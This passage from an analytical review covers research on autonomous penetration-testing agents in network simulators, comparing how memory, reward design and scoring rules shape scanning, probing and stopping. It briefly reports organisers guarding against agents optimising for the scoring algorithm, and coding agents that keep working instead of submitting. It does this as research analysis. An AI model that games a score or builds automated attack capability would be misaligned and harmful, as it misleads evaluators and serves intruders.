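The agent's value estimates are better evidence that it had learned something about the database service. The estimate fell by 44% when the first scan found no database, and more than doubled when a later scan found one. But the agent attacked the first host anyway. In a second published run, this time in the simulator, it went directly to the service subnet and scanned three hosts there. Janisch and colleagues write that it attacked those running the database, but in the steps they show, it attacked every host it had scanned. Neither run shows the agent leaving a host alone because of a scan result.

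### Was the detour wasteful?

The agent spent 11 of its 18 actions on the first subnet. Only one of the 11, the service scan at step 3, was clearly reasonable. At that point the agent had four new hosts and no information about any of them, so it had to start somewhere.

Seven of the other actions were process scans, which can't return anything in NASimEmu because its designers haven't yet added any processes. Training had failed to remove these mistakes. The agent tended to repeat them because they left its observation unchanged, and the same observation always gives the same probabilities for its next action. This tendency was useful the three times in this run that an exploit failed for no apparent reason, because the agent tried again and eventually succeeded.

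That leaves the three attempts to take over the first host. The scan had already shown that this host lacked a service found on every sensitive host, so it couldn't be a target. When the takeover succeeded, the estimate fell only from 6.47 to 6.28, as we would expect if the agent had little left to learn from it.

Taking over the host could still have been a sensible way to look further into the network. Whether there was more to find depends on the type of network. Janisch and colleagues say in their main text that it was the two-subnet type, but in the appendix that it was the three-subnet type. The appendix seems right, because the agent had discovered only five of the eight machines, and a scan from the DMZ should reveal every machine in the two-subnet type. The other three could have been in a database subnet behind the user subnet.

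If so, the agent had to take over a user machine to reach some of the most valuable hosts. But it never ran a subnet scan from that machine. It had trained only on networks with nothing behind the user subnet, so it had no experience of such a scan succeeding. I therefore think the first scan was reasonable search and the takeover was a waste, at least over these 18 actions. One more scan, run from the captured machine, could have made the takeover the most useful part of the attack.

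### Research on when to stop

Janisch and colleagues list the stopping problem as unexplored. NASimJax avoids it by keeping NASim's automatic ending. Simon and colleagues discuss NASimEmu as an attempt to make agents generalise. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which reviews attack simulators, also emphasises this part of NASimEmu's design.

An attacker might also stop because continuing is dangerous. Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping*, had already studied this in a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker decides only when to begin an intrusion and when to end it. During an intrusion, it gains from every step on which the defender does not act and loses if the defender acts. Under certain assumptions about the defender, the attacker's best strategy is to end the intrusion once the probability of a defensive action reaches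 a threshold.

This attacker doesn't have to search, because it knows the full state of the game and has no particular hosts to find. NASimEmu's attacker has to search but faces no defender. In a model with both search and a defender, the attacker would have two reasons to stop, and the risk of detection would raise the 7% threshold in the earlier example.

More recent studies look at agents built on language models. The instructions in *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for penetration-testing agents, list signs that an agent is stuck, such as repeated actions or a series of steps without new findings. They tell a stuck agent to review its strategy but not to give up automatically, partly because the benchmark may measure the extra steps. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) calls an attack a "stall" if it ends without success after a sustained period with no new finding and no meaningfully different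 approach. Neither treatment fits NASimEmu's network without targets, where the correct result is to find nothing and stop.

Work outside security suggests that language-model agents are poor at deciding when to stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents searching for evidence rarely stopped to answer, even after judging five results useless. When given a budget, they generally stopped because it had run out, not because the evidence was poor. NASimEmu's 20-step limit has a similar weakness because it ends the attack regardless of what remains.

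*Done, But Still Working* (2026) reports a related problem in agents that fix software. After the agents' first successful test, researchers asked whether they would submit their work, and they agreed in only 6–7% of 439 cases. Yet in 61–72% of the cases where they continued, the fix would already have passed the hidden tests. Instructing the agents to submit as soon as the fix worked reduced costs by 8.4%, and an external stopping rule saved a further 36%.

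An external rule might help in NASimEmu too, but it would have to estimate the chance that another target remains, and so would depend on an assumption about how common targets are. A coding agent can test whether its fix works, but an attacker has no test for whether it has found every target, because taking over the last sensitive host looks the same as taking over any other.

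## How an agent's memory changes the amount it scans

NASimEmu's agents repeated scans that had found nothing, because they had no record of having run them. Simon and colleagues tested the effect of memory more directly in StochNASim. They trained five agents with the same learning algorithm, PPO, and gave each a different way of keeping track of the past. Three of the five needed about the same number of steps to finish an attack, but one of the three scanned heavily and another apparently didn't scan at all.

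### What the agent sees after each action

An observation in StochNASim covers only the agent's latest action. If the agent scans a host's operating system, it sees the host's address and operating system, but the next observation replaces these with the result of its next action. After a failed exploit, it sees little more than an error flag, which doesn't identify the exploit or the host.

The observation is a table with a row for each host, and most entries are 1 for yes or 0 for no. A 0 under a service can mean either that the host doesn't run the service or that the agent has never scanned for it.

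*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in the game Battleship, where a player fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. In the hardest of the paper's three versions, the player sees only whether the last shot hit. In another, the player sees a grid of all past hits and misses, so it has nothing to remember. The paper also mentions the possibility of showing hits but not misses, which is closest to how StochNASim records services.

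Without memory, an agent can use a scan result only in its next action. In the earlier example, there are four exploits, one for each pairing of operating system and service, and exactly one works on the host. The agent scans the operating system for 1 point, then tries one of the two matching exploits at random for 3 points. This fails half the time, and the error flag then replaces the scan result, so the agent has to start again. Getting in takes 8 points on average. Scanning the services as well wouldn't help, because the second result would replace the first.

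That is still better than guessing among all four exploits, which would lose the agent 12 points. But an agent that could remember both scans would lose only 5. In a whole network, the agent without memory does worse than this example suggests, because after a failure it has no record of which host it was attacking.

The agent without stacked frames also has to act somewhat at random, because if it always responded to an error flag in the same way, it could repeat a useless action forever. The tuning results fit this, as the setting that encourages random actions accounted for about half of the variation in this agent's performance across tuning trials. The best value for that setting was 0.1, the highest available, compared with 0.01 for the agent with stacked frames.

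### Five kinds of memory

The baseline agent had no memory. The second agent used stacked frames, so it saw its most recent observations together, with the number set to eight after tuning. A scan result therefore stayed in view for only eight observations, and the agent had to scan a host shortly before attacking it.

The third agent received accumulated observations. A simple program adds a second table below the latest observation, and each entry in this table holds the highest value seen so far. Once a scan has found a service, the corresponding 1 stays in the table for the rest of the attack. Simon and colleagues compare this to the notes a human tester keeps.

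The agent also receives the latest observation because many actions leave the accumulated table unchanged. With the table alone, its input would be the same before and after such an action.

The table partly distinguishes absent services from unscanned ones. Every host has exactly one operating system, so a 1 for either system rules out the other. If a host is known to run at least one service, a 1 for that service also shows that the host has been scanned and that any service still marked 0 is absent. But on a host with no vulnerable services, the table looks the same before and after a scan.

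The other two agents had to learn what to remember. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, carries a fixed-size summary from step to step and learns what to add and what to discard. Transformer-XL instead keeps internal records of many earlier steps and learns which to use. Its tuned version had a memory length of 512 steps, far more than a successful attack requires.

### The experiment

StochNASim generated a new network of five to eight hosts for each attack, with new operating systems, services and processes. Two hosts were sensitive and worth 100 points each, and the attack ended when the agent had root access to both or had taken 5,000 steps. The agent chose from 96 actions, 12 for each of up to eight hosts. Simon and colleagues set the step limit at roughly ten times the average length of an attack by a random agent, because cutting attacks off too early would have made the problem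 artificially easier.

Each method had 250 tuning trials of up to 5 million steps. The researchers then retrained each tuned agent with five random seeds and tested it at regular intervals on 100 newly generated networks.

The agent with accumulated observations learned fastest, taking about half as long as Transformer-XL and a quarter as long as the others. It also earned the highest reward at every network size. The agent without memory eventually reached both targets, but took far more steps. The LSTM agent needed almost twice as many steps as the three best agents and had trouble moving into further subnets.

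### Equal step counts, different attacks

The three best agents used accumulated observations, stacked frames and Transformer-XL, respectively. They all finished in 15 to 20 steps on average, with total rewards between 140 and 180. To see how the agents achieved these results, Simon and colleagues ran the best trained model of each for 50 attacks and sorted its actions by type. They also examined one representative attack by each.

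The agent with accumulated observations spent a larger share of its steps on scanning than any other agent. It gathered information about a host, then chose a matching exploit and privilege escalation. The agent with stacked frames scanned a little. It matched its privilege escalations to what it had found but tried exploits one after another, and more than half of its actions were exploits. The Transformer-XL agent tried exploits until one gave it user access, then privilege escalations until one gave it root.

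Simon and colleagues write that the Transformer-XL agent appears to have learned no scanning behaviour. If StochNASim keeps NASim's discovery requirement, this can apply only to scans of individual hosts, since the agent would still need subnet scans to discover its targets. They list reachability as a condition for an exploit, but do not say that the agent must have discovered the target.

The earlier calculation of whether to scan first or try exploits and escalations in turn explains how such different attacks can take equally long. Suppose exactly one of four exploits and one of four escalations works on each host, and even the right one fails 10% of the time. The agent has to take over the DMZ server, worth 5 points, and the two sensitive hosts. The averages below leave out subnet scans and discovery rewards.

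| Strategy | Points lost per host | Steps for three hosts | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the operating system, services and processes, then act | 9.7 | 15.7 | 176 |
| Try exploits in turn, then scan the processes and escalate | 13.2 | 15.2 | 166 |
| Try exploits and escalations in turn | 17.7 | 17.7 | 152 |

(The middle row assumes that the successful exploit reveals the operating system, which leaves two possible escalations, and that a process scan then identifies the right one.)

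These rough estimates fall within the reported ranges for both steps and rewards. Scanning replaces failed attempts with about the same number of scans, so it saves few steps, but each scan deducts 1 point instead of the 3 deducted for a failed attempt. If exploits and escalations also deducted only 1 point, the three rewards would be about 189, 190 and 187, and the advantage of scanning over brute force would shrink from 24 points to 2.

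The ranking of the agents therefore depends heavily on the 3:1 cost ratio. Simon and colleagues reasonably justify the ratio by the effort an exploit takes and its higher risk of detection or disruption. But nothing in StochNASim detects the attacker or crashes a host, so the ratio alone makes brute force a poor strategy. In a network with 20 possible exploits per host, brute force would also take many more steps.

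### Were the scans on the target path?

A breakdown by type of action can't show how much of the heavy scanning was off-path probing, because it counts a service scan of a sensitive host the same as one of a worthless host. It also gives scans as a share of all actions, which can rise because an agent scans more or because it makes fewer failed attempts.

The short attacks limit off-path probing. In the estimate above, full scans and attacks on three hosts take 15.7 steps, and subnet scans add one or two. Attacks average no more than 20 steps, which leaves about three for other actions. An agent that scanned its targets this thoroughly couldn't also have examined every worthless host in the larger networks. One that scanned its targets less thoroughly would have had more steps left for other hosts.

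The way StochNASim generates networks may also have made searching easier. Every agent except the one with the LSTM earned its highest average reward in networks with seven hosts. Simon and colleagues attribute this to the seventh host always being last in the user subnet, which gives the agents a reliable guess about where to attack. An eighth host creates another subnet, and every agent except the one without memory performed worse. An agent may therefore know from training where to look even in a newly generated network, and can skip some of the search.

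### Why the larger memory didn't lead to more scanning

Transformer-XL can hold every scan result from an attack, so a lack of space doesn't explain why it avoided scanning. Different kinds of memory may make different alternatives to scanning possible, but Simon and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The accumulated table leaves out the error flags, so it holds no record of failed exploits. After two failures in a row, the agent sees the same table it saw after one. It can't work through a list of exploits because it can't tell which ones it has tried, so without scanning it would have to guess. In the example with four exploits, scanning for both the operating system and the services therefore saves this agent 7 points on average. An agent that can remember its failures could try the exploits in turn, so scanning would save it only 2.5.

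Stacked frames and Transformer-XL keep the error flags. If such an agent always tries exploits in the same order, it can tell which one comes next by counting its recent failures. Its memory makes brute force workable, so it gains less from scanning.

Learning to scan is also harder than learning to use brute force. At the start of training, an agent doesn't know how to respond to a scan result, so a scan only subtracts a point. To find out that scans are useful, it has to keep running them until it learns to choose the matching exploit. The accumulated table makes this easier because the relevant facts always appear in the same place, whereas Transformer-XL has to learn to retrieve and combine them. Transformer-XL's tuned setting for random actions started at 0.0001, the lowest value available, and fell during training. With so little encouragement to experiment, an agent could easily settle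 on brute force before learning how to use a scan.

The agents also differed in ways unrelated to memory. Transformer-XL came from a different software library, and the researchers tuned every method separately. Separate tuning gave each method a fair chance, but these differences make it harder to attribute a change in behaviour to memory alone. Tao and colleagues show that such comparisons can mislead. In several of their simulated movement tests, agents with recurrent memory and incomplete information did better than agents without memory that could see everything. Changing the size of the neural network or the number of parallel simulations also had large effects. The StochNASim experiment therefore shows that this Transformer-XL agent didn't learn to scan, but not whether a better-trained one would.

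The later NASimJax study suggests that the two approaches work well together. Simon and colleagues gave every agent accumulated observations and gave some an LSTM as well. The agents with an LSTM solved a larger share of networks at almost every setting. The LSTM might help by recording what the accumulated table omits, such as failed attempts and scans of hosts with no vulnerable software. The study doesn't report whether the LSTM changed how much the agents scanned.

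Accumulated observations have a further weakness in networks that change during an attack. The table keeps the highest value seen, so a service that disappears stays in it as a 1, even after a new scan no longer finds it. Rescanning would help for only one step, so the agent would have little reason to do it. Simon and colleagues recognise that hand-designed memory could become brittle in such networks, and would prefer agents that learn what to remember.

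### What an agent can memorise during training

An agent's memory within an attack is different from what it learns over many attacks. If the agent always trains in the same network, it can learn which exploits work on each host and won't need to scan to find them.

Simon and colleagues tested this with two groups of five accumulated-observation agents, each trained for 1 million steps. One group trained on four fixed networks, one of each size from five to eight hosts. The other trained on newly generated networks.

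The first group finished learning after about 250,000 steps, and its results varied less during training, but its attacks transferred poorly to new networks. The second group needed the full 1 million steps but could apply what it had learned to new networks. Choosing agents by their training curves alone might therefore have been a mistake.

Simon and colleagues explain that an agent trained on only four networks can memorise a sequence of attacks. In the three-host estimate, an agent that already knew the right exploits and escalations could skip all nine scans of individual hosts and earn about 185 points, while one that scans first would earn 176. The study doesn't report scan counts for this test, so we don't know whether the agents trained on four networks stopped scanning.

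### EPPTA's learned belief

An earlier paper, *EPPTA* (Li, Zhang and Yang, 2023), tried to give its agent something closer to the belief in a POMDP by adding a belief module alongside PPO and an LSTM. A full belief would need a probability for every possible state of the network, and there are far too many states for that. EPPTA instead keeps one table the size of the network state, meant to hold the average over all states the agent considers possible. If the agent assigned a 70% chance to a host running a service, the entry for that service on that host would be 0.7.

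The module updates the table in two stages, like the Bayesian update. It first predicts how the latest action has changed the network and then corrects the prediction using the new observation. Neural networks learn both stages. During training, the agent incurs a penalty at each step that has two parts:

average of (b_t − o_t)² over entries where o_t ≠ 0, plus average of (b_t − b_{t−1})² over entries where o_t = 0

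Here b_t is the belief table at step t and o_t is the observation. The first part pushes the belief towards whatever the agent has just observed, and the second keeps the rest unchanged. (In practice, Li and colleagues replaced the strict division between zero and non-zero entries with weights chosen by experiment.)

Like StochNASim's observations, this penalty doesn't distinguish a service found to be absent from one that wasn't observed. If a scan shows that a service is absent and the simulator records this as 0, the penalty favors leaving the belief unchanged. For yes-or-no entries, StochNASim's accumulated table would incur no penalty, so EPPTA trains a neural network to approximate what the later agent gets by taking a maximum. The main learning objective can also shape EPPTA's belief, which might therefore pick up other patterns, but the penalty doesn't make the belief's entries accurate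 probabilities.

Li and colleagues tested EPPTA on six NASim networks with 3 to 95 hosts. They compared it with plain PPO, PPO with a recurrent memory, and an "oracle", the number of steps an expert would need with perfect choices and no failed actions.

| Hosts | Plain PPO | Recurrent PPO | EPPTA | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.1 steps | 6.7 | 6.9 | 6 |
| 8 | 12.9 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8 |
| 16 | 2,000 (the limit) | 9.0 | 8.7 | 8 |
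| 23 | 84.9 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 8 |
| 38 | 463.7 | 18.2 | 14.5 | 10 |
| 95 | 413.5 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 12 |

Memory greatly improved scores in the larger networks, and the belief module added a smaller improvement. In the 95-host network, EPPTA earned 229.8 points, recurrent PPO 224.6 and the oracle 234, while plain PPO lost 213.

But the agents trained and ran in the same fixed networks. In a network of 95 hosts, EPPTA took fewer than four extra steps compared with the oracle, and random failures probably account for some of those. No agent could reliably search 95 unfamiliar hosts for targets in so few extra steps, so EPPTA must have learned the route during training, much like the agents that Fragkos and Jones tested on their power-plant network.

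This also helps explain why recurrent PPO did well here while the LSTM agent struggled in StochNASim's much smaller networks. In a fixed network, the agent mainly has to remember how far it has got in a familiar attack. In a new network, it has to remember several scan results for each host and combine them to choose an exploit, so an agent can do well at the first task and still struggle with the second.

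Li and colleagues made the 23-host network harder by randomly isolating hosts, as a defender might, so that the agent couldn't obtain information about them. With a 30% chance of isolation, the average attack length rose from 14.8 to 16.6 steps for recurrent PPO and from 11.3 to 12.3 for EPPTA. With a 70% chance, recurrent PPO averaged 26.5 steps and EPPTA 14.9. This is the best evidence that the belief module helps when information is missing. Li and colleagues don't break actions down by type, so the extra steps could be repeated scans, failed attacks or detours.

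EPPTA also trained about 20 times faster than recurrent PPO on the largest network, in 2.45 hours instead of 49.1. It gained this speed by running many simulations in parallel. Its belief had little to do with the speedup, since EPPTA needed slightly more experience than recurrent PPO, 35 million steps compared with 30 million.

A newer design avoids confusing absent services with unscanned ones by calculating the belief with Bayes' rule. *Belief-State Engine* keeps the probabilities in a separate program and shows them to a language model, which chooses the next action without seeing the log of past actions and results. In its attack problem, an unscanned node keeps its initial probability of being vulnerable, whereas a negative scan lowers that probability, so the language model can distinguish unscanned nodes from those with negative scans. In tests on this problem and a simpler one, the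 design improved rewards and the accuracy of the agent's beliefs. Like Sarraute and colleagues' planner, however, it needs someone to supply the initial probabilities and the scans' error rates, which agents trained in StochNASim must learn from experience.

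## Full visibility as the goal in C-CyberBattleSim

In C-CyberBattleSim, an agent's goal can be to map the network, whereas most of the agents described so far map a network to take over particular hosts. Franco Terranova, Abdelkader Lahmadi and Isabelle Chrisment released this simulator in 2025 as an extension of CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft published in 2021. Each agent trains for one of three goals: control, disruption or discovery. An agent with the discovery goal has to find and inspect every host it can reach, including hosts that would be worthless to any other attacker.

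### Information as the result of an exploit

*A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) explains that the attacker's rewards in the original CyberBattleSim depend on the outcome of each action. In Microsoft's code, the attacker sees only the hosts it has discovered and has three kinds of action. It can exploit a weakness on a host it controls, exploit one on another host, or connect to a host with a password it has found. Some exploits serve as scans by returning information, such as the existence of other hosts or their passwords, and there is no separate category for scans.

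One of the simulator's built-in networks is a chain of hosts leading to a final one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Cyber-Attack Path Prediction in Communication Networks*, an early 2024 poster by Terranova, Lahmadi and Chrisment, reports that agents learned to take over the whole chain in about the fewest possible steps, whatever its length. But every host in a chain is on the path to the target, so this result can't show whether the agents would have probed hosts off that path.

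In C-CyberBattleSim, the agent starts with control of one randomly chosen host and knows of no others. According to C-CyberBattleSim's *POMDP Formulation*, at each step the agent chooses a host it controls, a target it has found, a weakness on the target and the effect it wants. One effect, which the simulator calls reconnaissance, reveals other hosts. Another, called discovery, reveals hidden features of a host the agent has already found, such as its weaknesses and firewall settings. To avoid confusion with the discovery goal, I will call these effects finding a host and inspecting it.

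Like unscanned services in StochNASim, a host's hidden features appear as zeros until the agent inspects the host. C-CyberBattleSim adds a separate entry that shows whether the host is visible, so the agent can tell hidden features from absent ones without remembering its own actions.

### Three goals and their ending rules

C-CyberBattleSim's *Threat Models and Reward Function* defines the goals as follows:

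| Goal | What the agent tries to do | When it has succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Take over as many hosts as possible | It has root access to every reachable host that it can control |
| Disruption | Disable as much of the network as possible | It has disrupted every reachable host that it can stop |
| Discovery | See the whole network, collect all its data and send the data out | It has found and inspected every reachable host, and has collected and exfiltrated their data |

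An attack can also end at a step limit or when a defender stops the agent. The simulator ends the attack in every case, so these agents, unlike those in NASimEmu, don't have to decide when to give up.

Under the discovery goal, the target path contains every reachable host, so off-path probing is impossible. Even an agent that already knew the whole network would have to probe all of it, as it would under a discovery requirement. The value of information can still affect the order in which the agent explores, but no longer how much it explores.

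The reward for taking action a after observation o is a weighted sum of bonuses minus a weighted sum of penalties:

R(o, a) = Σ_j w_j^B B_j(o, a) − Σ_k w_k^P P_k(o, a)

Each B_j is a bonus, each P_k is a penalty, and the w terms are their weights, which the user can change in a configuration file. The bonuses include one that grows with the number of hosts found and fixed amounts for making a host visible, collecting its data and exfiltrating the data. Achieving the goal earns a further bonus. The discovery bonuses in C-CyberBattleSim reward the task itself, whereas NASimJax's discovery reward is a small addition to a task about capturing hosts.

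Many of the penalties discourage redundant or impossible actions. The agent loses points if it inspects a host that is already visible, looks for data where there is none, tries a closed port, or is blocked by a firewall. Each exploit also carries a penalty based on how hard the weakness is to exploit. An agent can avoid the penalties for repetition by keeping track of what it has done. The rules still encourage it to explore the whole network, because if it skips any part, it loses the bonuses for those hosts and the final bonus.

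The penalty for trying to collect data that isn't there can also make inspection useful for choosing later actions. If inspecting a host shows whether it holds data, the agent can skip collection attempts that would fail. But under the discovery goal, it would have to inspect the host anyway.

### Control also requires a broad map

The control goal requires an agent to find nearly the same hosts as the discovery goal. If an agent can reach and control 20 other hosts, ten of which hold data, and each successful search reveals four new hosts, it needs five searches to find them all under either goal. For discovery, it then needs 20 inspections and 20 actions to collect and exfiltrate the data, for a total of 45 successful actions, plus any takeovers needed to get past firewalls. For control, it needs 20 takeovers and up to 20 privilege escalations, for a total of 25 to 45 successful actions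 including the searches.

The discovery and control agents find the same hosts and differ mainly in what they do to each one. Their maps of the network would differ more if they couldn't take over some of the hosts. The discovery agent would still have to find and inspect those hosts, while the control agent could ignore them unless they led to others.

A control agent doesn't know in advance which hosts it can take over, so inspecting a host might save it some failed attempts. However, how the simulator chooses actions may remove this benefit. According to C-CyberBattleSim's *DRL Agent Spaces*, the agent's neural network produces a list of numbers, and the simulator carries out the valid action whose description is numerically closest. Designers can also exclude actions they know to be impossible, such as exploiting a weakness that a host doesn't have. If these filters cover weaknesses the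 agent has not yet seen, it can attack an uninspected host without risking an exploit that doesn't fit. Only the discovery goal would then give the agent a strong reason to inspect hosts. NASimJax's filter raises the same concern.

The disruption goal gives the agent an incentive to map the network early. Exploits work only on running hosts, and a successful disruption shuts the host down. If a host can reveal others, the agent should use it to find them before disabling it, since there may be no other way.

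### What the 2024 reward paid for

Terranova, Lahmadi and Chrisment (2024), in *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Attack Paths Prediction*, had earlier trained agents for control in a modified version of CyberBattleSim. They based their reward function on Microsoft's and chose weights that favoured control over gathering information:

R = 5 × (value of hosts taken over) + 5 × (new hosts found) + 3 × (new passwords found) + 7 × (first success) − cost − penalty

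The "first success" term is 1 when an action succeeds for the first time and 0 otherwise. The penalty covers suspicious, failed and repeated actions. (These are the weights for the 2024 experiments and not necessarily Microsoft's defaults.)

Hosts have random values from 0 to 100, so taking over an average host earns about 250 points, compared with 5 for finding one. Finding 100 hosts would earn 500 points, about as much as taking over two average hosts. The first-success bonus is larger than the bonus for a new host, so the agent also has some reason to try each exploit once, whatever it expects to find.

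Four exploits return information. Two reveal neighbouring hosts together with passwords, and the other two reveal only that the hosts exist. Finding a host without its password helps a control agent only if a password it already holds also works there. In these networks, the chance that two hosts share a password is between 10% and 33%. Even a 10% chance of taking over an average host is worth about 25 points, five times the discovery bonus, although it is worth less if the agent would have found the host later anyway.

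Setting the discovery bonus to zero would probably not stop these agents from mapping widely, because every host has some value and any undiscovered host might be worth taking over. In NASimJax, by contrast, the discovery reward alone can make a worthless subnet attractive.

### Tests on unfamiliar networks

Terranova and colleagues wanted a single agent that could attack networks of any size, so they limited what it sees at each step to one host it controls, one possible target and a few totals, such as the number of hosts discovered. The agent can attack the target, search the host it controls, or switch to the next or previous host in either of two lists.

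To measure how hard a network is, they drew two graphs of it. In the discovery graph, an arrow runs from host u to host v if a weakness on u reveals that v exists. In the access graph, an arrow means that a weakness on u reveals a working password for v. The connectivity of either graph is

C = 1 − L/(2(N − 1))

where N is the number of hosts and L is the average length of the shortest path between two hosts. Pairs with no path between them count as 2(N − 1). A network's overall score gives a weight of 75% to the access graph and 25% to the discovery graph.

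The control goal covers the hosts an agent can reach through the access graph, while the full-visibility goal covers those it can reach through the discovery graph. The second set is normally at least as large, because an exploit that reveals a password also reveals the host the password belongs to.

The researchers generated 500 networks of 50 to 100 hosts and sorted them into five groups by connectivity. They dropped the least connected group because it had too few significant weaknesses. They split each remaining group into 60 networks for training, 20 for choosing the best version of the agent and 20 for the final test. They compared six learning algorithms, training each 20 times per group for 250,000 steps.

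PPO did best, and adding an LSTM memory to it made the results worse. In NASimJax, agents with an LSTM usually did better. The results differ possibly because the observation in C-CyberBattleSim already records which exploits the agent has tried on a host, so a learned memory adds less.

The choice of training group made little difference. After 500 steps, PPO agents controlled between 57.5% and 59.7% of the reachable hosts on average across all four test groups, depending on the group they had trained on. Agents from the second-lowest of the four connectivity groups did best, and the researchers tested these in longer attacks as well:

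| Average result | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable hosts taken over | 59% | 65% | 69% |
| Attack routes discovered | 61% | 74% | 80% |
| Minimum actions needed, divided by actions used | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

An attack route is an arrow in the access graph. Between 500 and 1,500 steps, the share of routes discovered rose by 19 percentage points, but the share of hosts taken over rose by only 10. A newly discovered route leads either to a host the agent already controls, which makes the route redundant, or to a host the agent has a password for but hasn't entered. The study doesn't separate these cases, so we can't tell how many of the new routes were redundant.

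The last row shows that the agents used roughly three and a half times the necessary number of actions in the short attacks and five and a half times in the long ones. Off-path probing can't account for all of the excess, because the agents' narrow view also made them use steps to switch between hosts. If an agent has discovered 60 hosts and can move one place at a time in either direction around a circular list, it is on average about 15 moves away from a randomly chosen target. Finding more hosts makes the list longer and every later search slower. The reward function gives the agent points for each new host but doesn't account for the extra moves that a longer list requires.

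Terranova and colleagues also included a type of connection that never leads anywhere, to test whether agents would learn to ignore it. They don't report how often the agents tried it, which would have been a direct measure of pointless probing.

### From fixed lists to real weaknesses

The 2024 agents could attack new networks but could use only a small, fixed set of exploits, and adding another meant retraining them. *Scalable and Generalizable RL Agents for Attack Path Discovery* (2025), the paper that introduced C-CyberBattleSim, removed this restriction. A neural network compresses the visible part of the attacked network into a list of numbers whose length doesn't depend on the number of hosts. A language model does the same for the written description of each weakness. Similar weaknesses get similar numbers, so an agent may be able to exploit one that wasn't in its training.

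The simulated networks also became more realistic. According to *Continuous CyberBattleSim* (2026), the simulator uses data from Shodan, a search engine for Internet-connected devices, to set how common each weakness is. It then infers the effects of a weakness from its published description, whereas earlier versions relied more on handwritten rules.

Terranova and colleagues tested the new agents in 800 scenarios containing 829 real weaknesses. The agents scaled 9.3 times better on average than agents that treat each host and weakness as a separate item in a list. Agents trained in simpler scenarios averaged a generalisation score of 89% in more complex ones. On networks reconstructed from real and emulated scans, agents trained in the simulator earned 75% of the score they would have earned by training on those networks directly.

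These are good results for transfer, but the averages don't show whether agents trained for discovery mapped more of a network than agents trained for control. The 2024 experiments don't show this either, since all their agents trained for control. The software would make such a comparison fairly easy. According to C-CyberBattleSim's *Training the DRL Agent*, it can train agents for every goal in one batch, and it records how many hosts each agent controls, discovers and disrupts. If the reasoning above is right, control and discovery agents would find similar numbers of hosts in networks where almost everything can be taken over, but the discovery agents would inspect more of them.

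### Points for a known path

The AICA Challenge, a competition for autonomous cybersecurity agents run at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, uses almost the opposite rule. According to its *Evaluation methodology*, each version of a scenario has a fixed attack graph with a clear path from start to goal. An agent gains points for every correct step on that path and none for finding other hosts.

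The agent loses points for repeating an action with the same parameters, such as scanning the same network twice, and for using the wrong exploit. It also loses points if it fails to finish, misreports its results or gets caught by a defender. Every message it sends lowers the score slightly, so even a first scan of an irrelevant subnet counts against it.

The organisers illustrate the effect with their own rule-based agent. In the third scenario, a defender blocks messages after the agent has sent a certain number. The agent works out how long the block lasts but never tries to learn what triggers it. Each time the block expires, the agent resends the blocked actions and soon triggers another block, so its score falls sharply. Better information about the defender would have saved it many messages, but the scoring does not directly reward gathering that information.

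The deduction for repeated scans would also discourage useful rescanning if a defender changed the network during the attack.

Path scoring also penalises an agent for not knowing the map. Suppose four branches lead away from the starting host, each with three hosts in a row, and the target is at the end of one of them. An agent with the map probes three hosts, while an agent without it has to follow one branch after another to the end, probing 3, 6, 9 or 12 hosts with equal probability. On average, it probes 7.5 hosts, 4.5 of them off the path, even though no search strategy could do better without some clue.

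Here is how the rules compare in this example, assuming that the agent can control every host:

| Rule | Hosts that count | Hosts probed without a map | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery goal | 12 | 12 | Which hosts are reachable |
| Control goal | 12 | 12 | Which hosts are reachable and controllable |
| Path scoring | 3 | 7.5 on average | The target and the correct path to it |

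Under path scoring, an agent that happens to choose the right branch first scores better than an equally skilled agent that chooses it last. The AICA Challenge reduces the effect of luck by averaging scores over several episodes, but it also deducts points if the scores differ too much. An agent could therefore also lose points for variation caused by blind choices between branches.

If an agent received path points after every step in training, it could memorise the route through a fixed network without learning to search, because a rise in the score would show that the last step was on the path. The organisers avoid this by keeping the exact weights secret and restricting how often participants can submit an agent. They say these restrictions are mainly meant to stop agents from optimising for the scoring algorithm. Current learning methods need enormous numbers of training runs, as *The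 Road Towards Autonomous Cybersecurity Agents* (2023) points out. An agent could therefore hardly learn from such occasional scores, which are mostly useful to the people who build the agents.

### Who needs the map?

All these rules depend on information the agent doesn't have. C-CyberBattleSim generates the network and can compute which hosts are reachable from the agent's starting point. Nobody has to decide which host matters or which route is correct, so the same rule works in hundreds of random networks. Path scoring requires both decisions, as well as a way to handle alternative routes. The AICA Challenge avoids having to handle alternative routes by fixing the attack graph in advance.

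The simulator's ending rule also tells a discovery agent when its map is complete, which a real attacker couldn't know.

In the procedure that Terranova and colleagues describe, however, a security analyst first scans the network with ordinary tools and builds a complete model of it. The agent then attacks this model many times, rather than entering an unknown network, and the analyst looks for weaknesses and hosts that come up often. The agent spends its time rediscovering what the analyst has already mapped, but this is harmless because the purpose is to predict routes that an attacker might take.

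The 2024 agent was trained without a specific target because defenders rarely know an attacker's goal in advance. I think this is reasonable for finding weak points. But an agent that earns points for every host will tend to visit more of the network than an attacker who wants one database, so its search is poor evidence of how widely a real attacker would scan.

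## Language-model agents in simulated networks

Training gave Terranova and colleagues' control agents a reason to visit every host, because each one earned them points. A language model that has never trained in the simulator reads a description of the task and of what it has found so far, then writes its next action. If it also scans widely, something other than a learned reward must be responsible. It may be following its instructions, repeating habits from human writing about security, losing track of earlier results, or searching because it doesn't know where the target is.

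The Stratosphere Laboratory in Prague has tested both language models and trained agents in its simulator, NetSecGame, which Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues introduced in *Out of the Cage* (2023).

### The rules of NetSecGame

The attacker starts with control of one office computer and an external server. It wins by copying a particular piece of data to that server. It has five kinds of action:

- scan a network to find its hosts
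- scan a host to find its services
- exploit a service to take over a host
- search a host it controls for data
- copy data from one controlled host to another

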